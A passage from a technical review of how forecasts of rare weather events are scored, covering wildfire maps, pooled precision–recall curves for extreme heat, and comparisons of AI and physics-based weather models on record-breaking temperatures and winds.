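| Model output | Real probability |
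|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12% |
| 0.9 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 10% |

A cutoff of 0.5 therefore means only "more likely than usual", which is the rule the Peirce score favours. The inflated probabilities also affect the drones. Their planning program looks for routes with the highest total probability, so a cell at 0.9 counts 1.8 times as much as one at 0.5, although its real risk is about nine times as high. Dividing the odds by 850 before planning would fix this without retraining the model.

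The choice of fire-free cells also matters, even when their number stays the same. *CanadaFireSat* (Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues, 2026) has two test sets for Canada's 2023 fire season. In the ordinary set, fire-free samples cover all kinds of weather, including days when hardly anything could burn, so a standard fire weather index already separates many of them from the fires. For the harder set, the researchers picked fire-free samples with about the same fire weather, season and land cover as the fires. To do well on this set, a model must have learned something about how fires start. The real landscape has both kinds of cells, and the share of easy ones affects precision as much as the ratio of fire to fire-free cells does.

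### Days without fire

Alvi, Costa Saura and Epicoco (2026), in *Operational evaluation of data-driven forest fire forecasting models*, show that a selected test set can also rank models in the wrong order. They compared four neural networks that forecast fires in Greece, the Balkans and western Turkey on a 1 km grid. Three use data from a single day, and the fourth, a ConvLSTM, uses data from ten consecutive days. On a test set with two fire-free samples for every fire, the ConvLSTM had the lowest F1, 0.80, against 0.82 to 0.83 for the others.

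They then ran the models on the whole region for 149 summer days in 2020 and 2021, again with a cutoff of 0.5. On the 103 days with fires, they measured the share of burning cells each model flagged. The median was 0.92 for the ConvLSTM and 0.82 to 0.84 for the others. On days without fires, when every flagged cell is a false alarm, the ConvLSTM gave probabilities close to zero for more of the region than the other models did.

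Testing a model on fire-free days is useful because it needs no matching rule and is easy for firefighters to understand. Alvi and colleagues point out that a high probability on a fire-free day isn't always a mistake, since dangerous conditions don't always lead to a fire. But a model that keeps flagging large areas across many such days will send crews out for nothing.

The test has two gaps. First, Alvi and colleagues judge false alarms by the shape of the distribution of probabilities instead of counting cells above 0.5. They suggest a region-wide false alarm rate as the next step, which would let readers compare the models directly. Second, they never check false alarms on days with fires. A model that flagged the whole region on days with fires and nothing on other days would get a perfect result, although its maps wouldn't show a crew where to go.

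### Cutoffs from another year

Researchers usually tune a cutoff on past years, which avoids the inflated scores that come from tuning on the test data. But fire seasons vary much more from year to year than weather usually does. CanadaFireSat uses 2022 for tuning and 2023 for testing, and fires burned 1.38 million hectares in Canada in 2022 and 14.01 million in 2023. This tenfold difference is much smaller in the sampled data, where 11.5% of the small patches burned in 2022 and 19.6% in 2023. A cutoff tuned on the 2022 sample could still be wrong for 2023, and neither sample shows how well it would work on the full map.

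Jiang and Sun (2026), in *PYROADAPT*, show how much recall can change from year to year. They forecast fires in nine cells in the Yosemite area, and for each test year they chose the cutoff with the best F1 on all earlier years. These are the results for their basic model, before they adapted it to the test year:

| Test year | Cell-days with fire (of about 3,285) | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 92 | 38% |
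| 2020 | 540 | 74% |
| 2021 | 363 | 56% |

The cutoff is only part of the reason. The model also ranked cells better in 2020, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81, compared with 0.68 in 2019 and 0.70 in 2021.

We can use the calibrated 10,000-cell map from the worked example to isolate the effect of the cutoff. Suppose the model gives the same probabilities every year, but the real odds of fire in every cell are a third as high in a quiet year and three times as high in a severe one. The ranking of the cells by fire risk stays the same every year.

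| Year | Fires | F1 at 0.5 | F1 at 0.3 | F1 at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 230 | **0.40** | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Normal | 500 | 0.45 | **0.50** | 0.41 |
| Severe | 958 | 0.39 | 0.56 | **0.61** |

An agency that tuned its cutoff in a normal year would use 0.3. In the severe year, recall at that cutoff would drop from 0.60 to 0.49, and the map would miss about 490 fires instead of 200. F1 would still rise from 0.50 to 0.56, but only because fires are more common. A lower cutoff would work better, but the agency can't know this in advance unless its model detects a severe year from the weather and raises its probabilities.

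### Comparing models at an equal flagged area

Giving every model the same number of "yes" cells and comparing hits, as in the worked example, is one way to avoid the tuning problem. It also suits wildfire agencies, which have a limited number of crews and aircraft each day.

Jiang and Sun did this for California in 2022. They divided the state into 666 cells and, for each model, flagged the 34 highest-scoring cells each day, about 5% of the state. The table compares their baseline, fine-tuned in the usual way, with a version trained to rank burning cells above others on the same day.

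| | Baseline | Ranking version |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at each model's own cutoff | 26.6% | 26.4% |
| Recall at each model's own cutoff | 46% | 54% |
| Hits with 34 cells a day | 2,866 | 3,210 |

The ranking version has no better F1 than the baseline, but it finds 12% more hits when both flag the same area. Judging from the F1 and recall figures, the baseline flagged about 100 cells a day and the ranking version about 125 at their own cutoffs, so the two F1 scores describe maps of different sizes. The result comes from one test year and three training runs. A hit is a cell with fire in it or next to it, so one fire can produce several hits.

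That definition of a hit is also a matching rule, applied to the observations before scoring. It raised the 2022 base rate from 0.9% to 6.1%, which raised the F1 of an "always yes" forecast from 1.8% to 11.4%. This study's F1 isn't comparable with one that counts only burning cells, because the two scores are for different events.

Comparing models at equal flagged areas matters most for claims about the worst fires. Among the 5% of burning cells that lost the most vegetation, the ranking version's recall was 40 percentage points higher than the baseline's. However, each model used its own cutoff, and Jiang and Sun caution that the numbers of alarms don't match, so some of the ranking version's gain must come from the extra cells it flagged.

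The evaluator still has to choose how much area a model may flag. In California, an average of 40 cells a day counted as having fire in 2022, so even a perfect model limited to 34 cells a day would miss some of them. A fixed daily number also forces a model to flag 34 cells on a wet winter day. The evaluator can instead flag the top 5% of cells over the whole year, which allows more warnings on dangerous days, but a model can then score well by identifying those days without identifying the places most at risk. Jiang and Sun trained on pairs of cells from the same day to avoid this. The daily limit suits an agency with a fixed number of crews, while one that can call in help from elsewhere in a bad week may prefer the yearly limit.

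## Extreme heat forecasts: combining precision–recall curves across the globe

Hapi and GloFAS each forecast a single flow per river cell, so each had one precision and one recall per return period. Many global weather models likewise forecast one temperature per cell, with no probability. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) drew a whole precision–recall curve for each model from such forecasts, combining results from thousands of places. In September 2026, Pic and colleagues showed that combining places this way can change which model looks better.

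### A curve from a single temperature

GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, forecasts up to 10 days ahead on a grid of 0.25° cells. Lam and colleagues compared it with HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a temperature as extreme heat if it was in the top 2% for that cell, month and time of day. The test covered summer temperatures over land more than 20° from the equator.

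A forecast counts as "yes" if its temperature exceeds this event threshold. To get more points, Lam and colleagues stretched each forecast away from the local median by a factor called the gain:

stretched forecast = median + gain × (forecast − median)

Suppose a cell has a median of 20 °C and an event threshold of 30 °C. A forecast of 28 °C is a "no" at a gain of 1, but a gain of 1.3 raises it to 30.4 °C, a "yes". Lam and colleagues varied the gain from 0.8 to 4.5 and plotted precision and recall at each value. The observed temperatures and the event threshold stayed the same, so varying the gain is a sweep over the cutoff.

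Pic and colleagues write the same method as a cutoff on the original forecast:

cutoff = median + (event threshold − median) / gain

In the example cell, the cutoff falls from 32.5 °C at a gain of 0.8 to about 22.2 °C at a gain of 4.5. It stays above the median at any gain, so the curve never reaches the point where every forecast is a "yes".

The sweep is particularly useful for AI models like GraphCast, which was trained to minimise squared error. This blurs the forecasts, as with the wildfire maps, so the model would miss many extremes at a gain of 1.

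GraphCast's curves were above those of HRES for forecasts 5 and 10 days ahead, but HRES was better at 12 hours. The results were generally similar for extreme cold and for events defined by the top 5% or 0.5%. Lam and colleagues scored each model against its own reference data: GraphCast against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and HRES against the starting conditions of later HRES forecasts. In *Beyond the record* (2026), the choice of reference changes which models have the best F1 for record temperatures.

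### The same gain, different operating points

To pool the cells, Lam and colleagues applied one gain everywhere, added up hits, misses and false alarms, and computed precision and recall from the totals. Pooling requires a rule for matching points on different cells' curves, and here points with the same gain are matched.

The gain accounts for the local climate, but not for how much the model's forecasts vary. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve in two places. The model's forecasts vary as much as the real temperatures in the first place, but only half as much in the second. At a gain of 2, the model forecasts extreme heat on 15% of days in the first place and 2% in the second. Extreme heat occurs on 2% of days in both, so the frequency bias is about 7.6 in the first place and 1 in the second.

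Such differences are likely in practice. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error varies less where the weather is harder to predict, so a model trained to minimize squared error will damp its forecasts more in some places than in others.

### Dominance and achievable curves

One forecast *dominates* another if its precision–recall curve is never lower and is higher somewhere. If the two curves cross, the better forecast depends on the user's cutoff. A forecast that dominates another in every place should still dominate it when the places' curves are combined, and Pic and colleagues ask whether it does.

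They compare *achievable* curves, an idea from Davis and Goadrich's *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (2006). On the 20-cell valley map, a cutoff of 0.5 gives three hits and one false alarm, while 0.6 gives the same three hits with no false alarm. The 0.6 cutoff is better, so the 0.5 point is not on the achievable curve. We can find the whole curve by drawing the ROC curve, taking its upper convex hull (the shape of a string stretched over the top), and converting the points on the hull to precision and recall. Isotonic regression, the recalibration method from the thunderstorm study, gives the same curve.

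The string's straight segments are valid because a forecaster can choose between two cutoffs at random. Davis and Goadrich warn against joining points on a *precision–recall* curve with straight lines. In one of their examples there are 20 events, and two cutoffs give 5 hits with 5 false alarms and 10 hits with 30 false alarms. Mixing the cutoffs to get 8 hits brings 20 false alarms, a precision of 0.29, whereas a straight line between the two points would give 0.35. The error can be much larger for rare events. In another example, with 433 events among about 56,600 cases, straight lines gave an area under the curve of 0.50 instead of the correct 0.031.

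One forecast dominates another on the precision–recall curve exactly when it dominates on the ROC curve, so if pooling makes two precision–recall curves cross, switching to ROC curves won't remove the crossing.

### Two places that agree until someone pools them

Pic and colleagues show the problem with two forecasts, A and B, at two places. Temperatures at both places follow the same bell curve, and the event is a temperature in the top 5%. A's correlation with the observed temperature is 0.85 and B's is 0.80, so A dominates B at both places. One of the forecasts varies twice as much at the second place as at the first.

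The paper gives this uneven spread to B, but then the pooled curves could not cross. With equal base rates, pooled recall and pooled false alarm rate are simple averages of the local values, so each pooled point for B is halfway between two points on its own ROC curve. That curve is concave, so the midpoint is on or below it, and uneven spread can only make B look worse. For the curves to cross, the better forecast must have the uneven spread, so A has it in the following table. The table shows A's results at a gain of 1, for 10,000 days at each place.

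| Forecast A | Place 1 | Place 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| "Yes" days | 500 | 2,054 | 2,554 |
| Hits | 280 | 471 | 751 |
| Precision | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

B reaches the same pooled recall at a gain of about 1.4, with a precision of 0.32, so it now looks better than A, although A is better at each place. A gives too many false alarms at place 2, where it already catches almost every event, and misses almost half the events at place 1. If we chose A's cutoffs to give the same number of "yes" days at each place, A would need only about 1,830 "yes" days in total for the same 751 hits, and its precision would be 0.41.

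At very high recall the order switches back, with a pooled precision of 0.14 for A and 0.11 for B when both forecasts catch 99% of events. The pooled curves therefore cross, and a reader could wrongly conclude that B is better for users who can tolerate some misses and A for those who can't.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. Pic and colleagues compared two-day-ahead forecasts for 2020 from HRES, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, at two grid points, one near Shetland and one in eastern Greenland. The event was a temperature in the top quarter for the place, month and time of day. To make the comparison fairer, they started all three models from the same initial conditions and evaluated them against the same reference, the European centre's operational analyses.

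| Method | HRES compared with GraphCast |
|---|---|
| Each grid point on its own | HRES dominates at both |
| Pooled at equal gain | The curves cross |
| Pooled at equal frequency bias | HRES dominates |

GraphCast in turn dominates Pangu-Weather at both points. A later method, from a study of record-breaking weather, shifts the forecast by a multiple of its local standard deviation instead of stretching it from the median. This allows for differences in spread, but the pooled curves of HRES and GraphCast still cross.

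### A reversal in the counts

Pooling can also reverse a comparison of two yes-or-no maps, even without curves. Suppose place 1 has 100 events and place 2 has 10.

| | A: hits | A: false alarms | A: F1 | B: hits | B: false alarms | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | 80 | 10 | **0.842** | 80 | 11 | 0.838 |
| Place 2 | 6 | 194 | **0.057** | 1 | 49 | 0.033 |
| Pooled | 86 | 204 | 0.430 | 81 | 60 | **0.645** |

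A has higher precision and F1 than B at both places. Its recall is the same as B's at place 1 and higher at place 2. But after pooling the two places, B's F1 is 50% higher than A's.

The reversal happens because the denominator of precision, the number of "yes" forecasts, depends on the forecaster. At place 2, where both models have very low precision, A made 200 "yes" forecasts and B made only 50, so that place has far more weight in A's pooled precision than in B's. Pic and colleagues give a smaller example, in which A is right in 4 of 5 "yes" forecasts at one place and 2 of 8 at another, while B is right in 6 of 8 and 1 of 5. A is more precise at each place, but pooled precision is 6/13 for A and 7/13 for B.

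Pooled recall and false alarm rate can't reverse like this, because their denominators, the numbers of events and non-events, are the same for every forecast.

Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. Harbord (2015) noted in *Spurious skill?* that forecasters already knew that mixing places with different event frequencies could distort the size of a score, but that they did not seem to realise it could also reverse a result.

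The pooled result in the table may still be right. Over the two places, A has 5 more hits and 144 more false alarms than B. A national agency that pays for every false alarm should prefer B unless a miss is at least 29 times as bad as a false alarm. The local F1 scores obscure this trade-off because, as the worked example showed, a miss counts for more in F1 when the score is low. A's F1 of 0.057 at place 2 implies that a miss is as bad as about 34 false alarms, while the pooled F1 scores imply a ratio between 2 and 4.

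The table can't show which model is more informative at place 2, because the two made such different numbers of forecasts there. If B had also made 200 "yes" forecasts at place 2 and caught five events, its pooled F1 would be 0.424, slightly below A's. Pic and colleagues prove a general rule for yes-or-no maps. If two forecasts have the same frequency bias at each place, and one has better precision and recall at every place, it is still better after pooling.

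### Recalibrating each place and matching frequency bias

Their remedy for whole curves follows from this rule.

1. Recalibrate each model's forecasts separately at every location with isotonic regression, which gives each location its achievable curve.
2. Label the points on each curve by frequency bias instead of by gain or temperature.
3. At each value of the frequency bias, add up the counts over all locations.
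4. Compute precision and recall from the totals, and repeat for the next value.

At a frequency bias of 1, for example, every model forecasts as many events at each location as occurred there. Differences in blurring or spread no longer matter, because the temperature cutoff that gives this number of "yes" forecasts can vary by model and location. If one model's curve dominates another's at every location, its pooled curve must also dominate.

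Step 3 needs fractional counts because recalibrated forecasts often have the same value on many days, so no cutoff may give exactly the required number of "yes" forecasts. Pic and colleagues then mix the two nearest cutoffs, as in the coin toss above. To show that fractional counts can be necessary, they construct an example with base rates of 0.9 and 0.1 in which no way of pooling whole-number counts can both keep the right order and produce achievable curves. A second version of their method matches locations by the sum of recall and false alarm rate instead of by frequency bias, and has the same guarantees.

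A single probability cutoff for all the recalibrated forecasts would work too. At a common cutoff, the last false alarm accepted in each place adds the same number of hits on average, so moving false alarms from one place to another couldn't add hits. If A dominates B everywhere, A could use as many false alarms as B in every place and get at least as many hits, and its best division of the same total would do at least as well. A common cutoff suits a user who acts at the same probability everywhere. Equal frequency bias is better for measuring how well a model picks out the hottest days *within* each place, because it doesn't reward knowing which places have more events.

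### What changed in the worldwide comparison

Pic and colleagues then repeated GraphCast's test over land worldwide, with the top 2% as the event and forecasts 2, 5 and 10 days ahead. They took the event thresholds from ERA5 data for 1979–2019 and again used the same starting conditions and reference for all three models.

| | Equal gain | Equal frequency bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather against HRES and GraphCast at the same lead time | Notably lower | Generally lower |
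| Pangu-Weather against their forecasts further ahead | Some curves cross | No crossings |
| Range of precision along the curves | Wider | Narrower |

Under the old method, Pangu-Weather's forecasts could therefore look worse, over part of the curve, than forecasts the other two models had made further in advance. This no longer happened with the new method, but Pangu-Weather still ranked behind both models, so the conclusion that matters most to someone choosing a model is the same. Pic and colleagues suggest that pooling at equal gain can inflate precision, which would explain the wider range.

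The guarantee doesn't settle the worldwide ranking here, because it applies only when one model dominates at every location, and none does. A pooled curve that is higher at every recall level therefore shows a lead only on the worldwide totals, which could hide large regions where the other model is better. In *Spatial aggregation of ROC and PR curves*, a poster on the same work, Pic, Zhang and colleagues explicitly warn against inferring local dominance from a higher pooled curve. A map of local results next to the pooled curve would show where each model is better.

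Overfitting is also more likely than in the thunderstorm study, because Pic and colleagues recalibrate each location separately on the same few forecasts that they score. With two forecasts a day over three summer months, each location has about 184 forecasts for a given lead time, and the top 2% would be about four events. Even random numbers would usually get a local curve above the base rate after such recalibration. Every model's curve improves, but not necessarily equally. Davis and Goadrich advise choosing the points of an achievable curve on separate tuning data. Recalibration also hides biases that matter to users of the original forecasts.

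Finally, all these methods add up counts, which assumes that an event is equally important wherever it happens. A 0.25° cell at 60° north is half as wide as one at the equator, so an unweighted total counts each square kilometre there about twice as much. Pic and colleagues suggest weighting counts by area as an extension. Weighting by population might make more sense for heat warnings, but it would measure something different. The top 2% of temperatures is also more dangerous in some places than in others. A fixed limit such as 35 °C may be closer to what harms people, but then most of the events would be in hot countries.

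### Pooled counts or averaged scores

The alternative to pooling is to compute a score for each place and average the results. In the two-place example, this gives A an average F1 of 0.450 and B 0.436, so A stays ahead. A model that scores higher in every place will also have the higher average, as long as both models' scores are averaged with the same weights.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, give another reason to be careful with pooling. They imagine two islands where the weather is unpredictable, and each day's forecast is a random draw from the island's own climate. The event is a temperature above zero. Suppose it happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. In 1,000 days on each island, the pooled totals would be as follows:

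| | Warm island | Cold island | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 841 | 159 | 1,000 |
| "Yes" forecasts | 841 | 159 | 1,000 |
| Hits | 708 | 25 | 733 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

The equitable threat score, which is CSI after removing the hits expected by chance, is zero on each island but 0.30 for the pooled counts. The forecasts appear skilful because they reflect the fact that one island is warmer. As the islands' climates grow further apart, any forecast that reflects the difference gets a nearly perfect score, which makes good and mediocre models hard to tell apart.

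Hamill and Juras found that pooling had a large effect on scores for real rain forecasts too. They scored one- to two-day forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day in the contiguous United States, for January and February over 25 years. The equitable threat score was about 0.415 from pooled counts, but about 0.28 when they divided the grid points into six groups by how often such rain falls and averaged the groups' scores, weighted by group size. Forecasts were more skilful in the wetter south-east and along the west coast, and those regions had most of the events, so they dominated the pooled score.

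One remedy Hamill and Juras suggest is to define events by local percentiles, as Lam and colleagues did. Every place then has about the same event frequency over the long run, but in a single summer a region with a severe heatwave can still supply many of the events. Local percentiles also don't prevent reversals, which occurred in the bell-curve example even though the two places had the same base rate. Hamill and Juras also advise running a no-skill forecast through the whole calculation to check that it gets the expected score. With equal-gain pooling, researchers could do this with random draws from each place's climate.

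Averaging has its own problems, mostly due to small samples. CAWCR's *Guidelines for computing aggregate statistics* recommend pooling daily results because pooled scores are more robust. In their example, a rain forecast has a frequency bias of 10 on one day, when almost no rain fell, and 1 on the other 29. The average of the daily biases is 1.30, but the pooled bias is 1.03.

F1 can vary as much, depending on how results from different subsets are combined. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz tested a text classifier on four subsets of data, with 15 positive cases among 1,504 in total. From the same predictions, they got an F1 of 58% by pooling the counts, 69% by averaging the four F1 scores, and 73% by averaging precision and recall and then computing F1 from those averages. In another test, the classifier made no "yes" forecasts on one subset, which left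 precision undefined. The average F1 was 67% if they counted that subset as zero and 89% if they skipped it, while pooling gave 77%.

These arguments for pooling are strongest when the groups are random samples of the same population. Forman and Scholz's subsets differ only by chance, so they share one true F1, and averaging F1 scores from small samples estimates it badly. Shetland and Greenland, by contrast, have lasting differences. A worldwide average of local F1 scores would still be unwise with four events per cell, because recall is undefined in a cell with no events and precision is undefined in a cell with no "yes" forecasts.

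A practical compromise is to pool neighbouring cells with similar climates until each region has enough events for a stable score, then compare the models region by region. The average over regions shows how a model does in a typical region, while the pooled total shows how many hits and false alarms it would produce overall. For either summary, first matching the number of "yes" forecasts the models issue in each region keeps different warning rates from deciding the ranking.

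## Record-breaking weather: AI and physics models ranked in opposite orders

AI weather models learn from past weather, so it isn't obvious that they can forecast heat or wind beyond anything on record. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that HRES, the European Centre's physical model, forecasts records better than leading AI models. Three other papers from 2026, however, ranked AI models higher for at least some records.

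### The case for the physics model

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same 0.25° cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied nearly all the models' training data. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with each cell and time counted separately.

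Over all forecasts for 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, with Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts the exception. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, and the gap was largest at short lead times. The results for 2018 were similar. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

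The AI models forecast fewer records than occurred, which a lower cutoff might fix. To test this, the researchers raised or lowered each forecast by up to 1.5 times its local standard deviation and drew precision–recall curves. HRES's curves were higher than GraphCast's for all three kinds of record at all lead times. The curves are pooled, and Pic and colleagues showed that pooling can change the order of models. Like Lam and colleagues, the researchers scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own operational analysis (the starting conditions of new HRES forecasts).

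### Scoring only the days when a record fell

If we keep only the days when a record fell, every "yes" is correct, so there are no false alarms, only hits and misses. Recall is then the only yes-or-no score we can compute, and a model that forecasts a record every day gets a perfect 1. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Errors in degrees have the same problem. Suppose that 37, 38, 39, 41 and 42 °C are equally likely tomorrow and the local record is 40 °C. One forecaster forecasts the average, 39.4 °C. Another runs a physical model once and gets one of the five temperatures at random. A third forecasts 41.5 °C whenever a record is possible. The table gives their root mean square errors in °C over many such days.

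| Forecast | Error, all days | Error, record days | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average, 39.4 °C | **1.85** | 2.16 | 0 |
| One run at random | 2.62 | 2.85 | 0.4 |
| Always 41.5 °C | 2.80 | **0.50** | **1** |

The third forecaster does worst over all days and by far the best on record days.

The example also shows why errors grow with the margin. The average is 2.1 °C too low on record days and 2.6 °C too low on days that reach 42 °C, even though it is the ideal forecast for minimizing squared error. *Beyond the record* proves that this happens with any ideal average, and concludes that growing underprediction isn't enough to show that AI models have a cap.

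GraphCast and similar models forecast something close to an average, while HRES is a single physical run. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that comparing the two is therefore not like for like. They found that HRES was warmer than the average of the European Centre's ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, which they attribute to a single run not being pulled towards the average.

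The difference between averages and single runs explains why AI models forecast too few records, but it would not by itself give HRES smaller errors on record days. In the table, the random run is also 2.1 °C too low on record days on average, and its error is larger than that of the average forecast. A run drawn at random from an ensemble would be above the ensemble's average in only about half of the cases, whether or not a record fell. So if HRES has smaller errors on records, its forecasts must contain more information about them, run too hot in general or benefit from the choice of reference data.

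Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma, so they published the errors for all days alongside those for records. They also ran a second test on cases where HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES performed better again. This test doesn't reward over-forecasting in the same way, but it leaves out every record that only one of the models forecast.

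### A score for the part of a forecast above the record

Threshold-weighted scores focus on extremes but still count every day. The version in these papers is based on the Brier score. A probability forecast implies a chance that the temperature will exceed any given value, such as 36 °C. Adding up the Brier scores for all possible values gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up only the Brier scores for temperatures above a chosen value, here the record.

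In the example, the chance of exceeding any temperature between 40 and 41 °C is 0.4, and between 41 and 42 °C it is 0.2. Lower scores are better. If the day reaches only 38 °C, the score is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20, a penalty for the false alarm. If it reaches 42 °C, the score is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.00. The average over the five outcomes is 0.40. The score is proper because past data fix the record in advance.

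The score treats a single temperature as a 100% certain forecast. The average forecast then scores 0.60, the random run 0.80 and the constant 41.5 °C forecast 1.10, where lower is better. The score penalises over-forecasting, but it ranks the average, which never forecasts a record, above a realistic run. Scoring only the record days is unfair to forecasts of the average, whereas a threshold-weighted score on single values tends to favour them.

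### What recalibration forgives

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, therefore convert every single-valued forecast into probabilities before scoring it. They extend the isotonic regression from the thunderstorm study so that it gives a probability for every possible temperature. A model that is always three degrees too cool then scores the same as it would without the bias.

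They recalibrated HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi separately in each 1.5° cell of the globe, using 702 forecasts from 2020 at each lead time, and scored all four against ERA5. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable (temperature, wind, air pressure and rain), every kind of monthly record and every lead time. The models ranked much the same for records as for ordinary weather.

However, the correction is fitted to the same outcomes used to score it. Only about a third of cells had any heat record in 2020. In the rest, the corrected forecasts give a record zero probability, so every model gets a perfect score of zero, even one that forecast records there all year. Recalibration therefore removes the penalty for false alarms in those cells, as well as for the AI models' tendency to forecast too few records. The cells that did have records averaged about three each, so chance can have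 a large effect on the fit.

Biegert and colleagues call the result a measure of *potential* accuracy, and they show that this particular correction couldn't achieve it for future records. When fitted to past data, the correction gives zero probability to anything hotter than those data contain, so every model would get the same score on records. When they fitted the correction on 2018–19 and tested it on 2020, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES mostly held for the most extreme 1% of values, but the scores fell further short of their potential as the thresholds became more extreme. Forecasting records requires a method that can extrapolate beyond its data. *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (2026) tests rolling corrections, which build up their history as the year goes on.

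Zhang himself is a co-author of a follow-up that Biegert and colleagues describe. It covers records in 2022 and compares HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, all with the same starting conditions and the same reference. The order depended on the score:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Error on observed records only | HRES ahead |
| Threshold-weighted score after recalibration | HRES best at short lead times, no consistent leader later |
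| Threshold-weighted squared error, no recalibration | HRES worst at longer lead times |

HRES's threshold-weighted errors came mostly from false alarms, while the AI models' came mostly from misses. The researchers attribute the changes in ranking mainly to calibration rather than discrimination. The models therefore differ largely in how readily they forecast a record, which a different cutoff can change. HRES still did better at short lead times after the correction, so it seems to have extra information there.

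### AI ensembles against the physics ensemble

Models that issue probabilities themselves don't need recalibration. Several recent AI models do this by producing dozens of forecasts for the same day, like the European Centre's 50-member physics ensemble. Two papers from October 2026 compared such ensembles on record-breaking weather over land in 2022.

| | Wessel and colleagues | *Beyond the record* |
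|---|---|---|
| AI ensembles | WeatherNext 2, WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, GenCast-mini |
| Records | Heat | Heat, cold and wind |
| Lead times | 12 hours to 5 days | 2 to 10 days |
| Grid | 0.25° | 1.5° |
| Main reference | Operational analysis | ERA5 |
| Improvement over the physics ensemble on record heat (threshold-weighted CRPS) | About 20% or more at 3 days | 18% to 34% at 2 days |

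Wessel and colleagues also applied a standard statistical correction to the physics ensemble, fitted on forecasts from 2018 and 2019. For record heat three days ahead, the correction improved the Brier score by 14% over the uncorrected ensemble, compared with 24% for WeatherNext 2 and 21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 physics forecasts made 36 hours before and all 50 made 12 hours before, while both AI ensembles still assigned some probability to such heat.

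Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. But this measure again counts only record days, so over-forecasting improves it. The corrected physics ensemble scored best, at 9% to 16%, although its probabilities implied about 40% more records than occurred. The Brier and threshold-weighted scores are better evidence for the AI ensembles' lead.

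*Beyond the record* also finds that AI ensembles lead on temperature records, but it splits the improvement into days with and without a record. For WeatherNext 2 two days ahead, about 99% of the gain on record heat came from days when no record fell. When records did fall, its CRPS was 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. For the other three AI ensembles, fewer false alarms accounted for 54% to 58% of the gain. Fewer false alarms help anyone who has to act on warnings, but they don't show that a model can predict the worst heat.

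The AI ensembles' lead on record heat grew as the margin over the old record increased. When temperatures beat the record by at least two standard deviations (calculated from each year's local maximum for that month), the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 55% to 62% better than the physics ensemble's. The physics ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. There were only 28 such cases in the year, and some in neighbouring cells probably came from the same heatwave. The comparison also has no simple baseline, so always predicting no such heat might have beaten the physics ensemble too.

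Results for wind were more mixed. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles had threshold-weighted scores for record wind that were 16% to 19% better than the physics ensemble's, while GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, scored 29% worse. For the largest margins ten days ahead, only ArchesWeatherGen still had an advantage.

### Two versions of the truth

ERA5 and the operational analysis are both reconstructions of the weather from observations and a physical model. ERA5 uses an older version of the European Centre's model with grid cells about 31 km wide, while the operational analysis uses a newer version with cells about 9 km wide. They often differ on which records were broken. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 in both.

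*Beyond the record* shows how much this matters by rescoring single-valued forecasts for 2020. The next table covers heat records forecast two days ahead. The last two columns give the root mean square error in °C for the same cases, the records in ERA5, and differ only in which temperature counts as true.

| Model | F1, ERA5 | F1, operational analysis | Error, ERA5 | Error, operational analysis |
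|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.290 | **0.533** | 2.27 | **0.87** |
| GraphCast | 0.466 | 0.398 | **1.42** | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.481 | 0.393 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | **0.484** | 0.376 | **1.42** | 1.49 |

HRES ranks last on both measures when scored against ERA5 but first on both when scored against the operational analysis. A trade-off between misses and false alarms at the chosen cutoff can't explain the reversal in F1, because GraphCast has higher precision and recall than HRES against ERA5 and lower values of both against the operational analysis. HRES forecast about 30% too few heat records relative to one reference and 55% too many relative to the other.

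Some two-day forecasts match their own reference better than the two references match each other. For heat records, treating one reference as a forecast of the other gives an F1 of 0.43. HRES scores 0.53 against the analysis from its own model, and GraphCast scores 0.47 against ERA5, its training data.

Zhang and colleagues tested HRES against AI models using the operational analysis as a common reference, and HRES still performed better. But they kept the record thresholds from ERA5, and the number of wind records rose from 53,345 to 338,235. Many of these must reflect differences between the two datasets more than unusual weather. HRES shares the analysis's finer detail, which probably raises its score.

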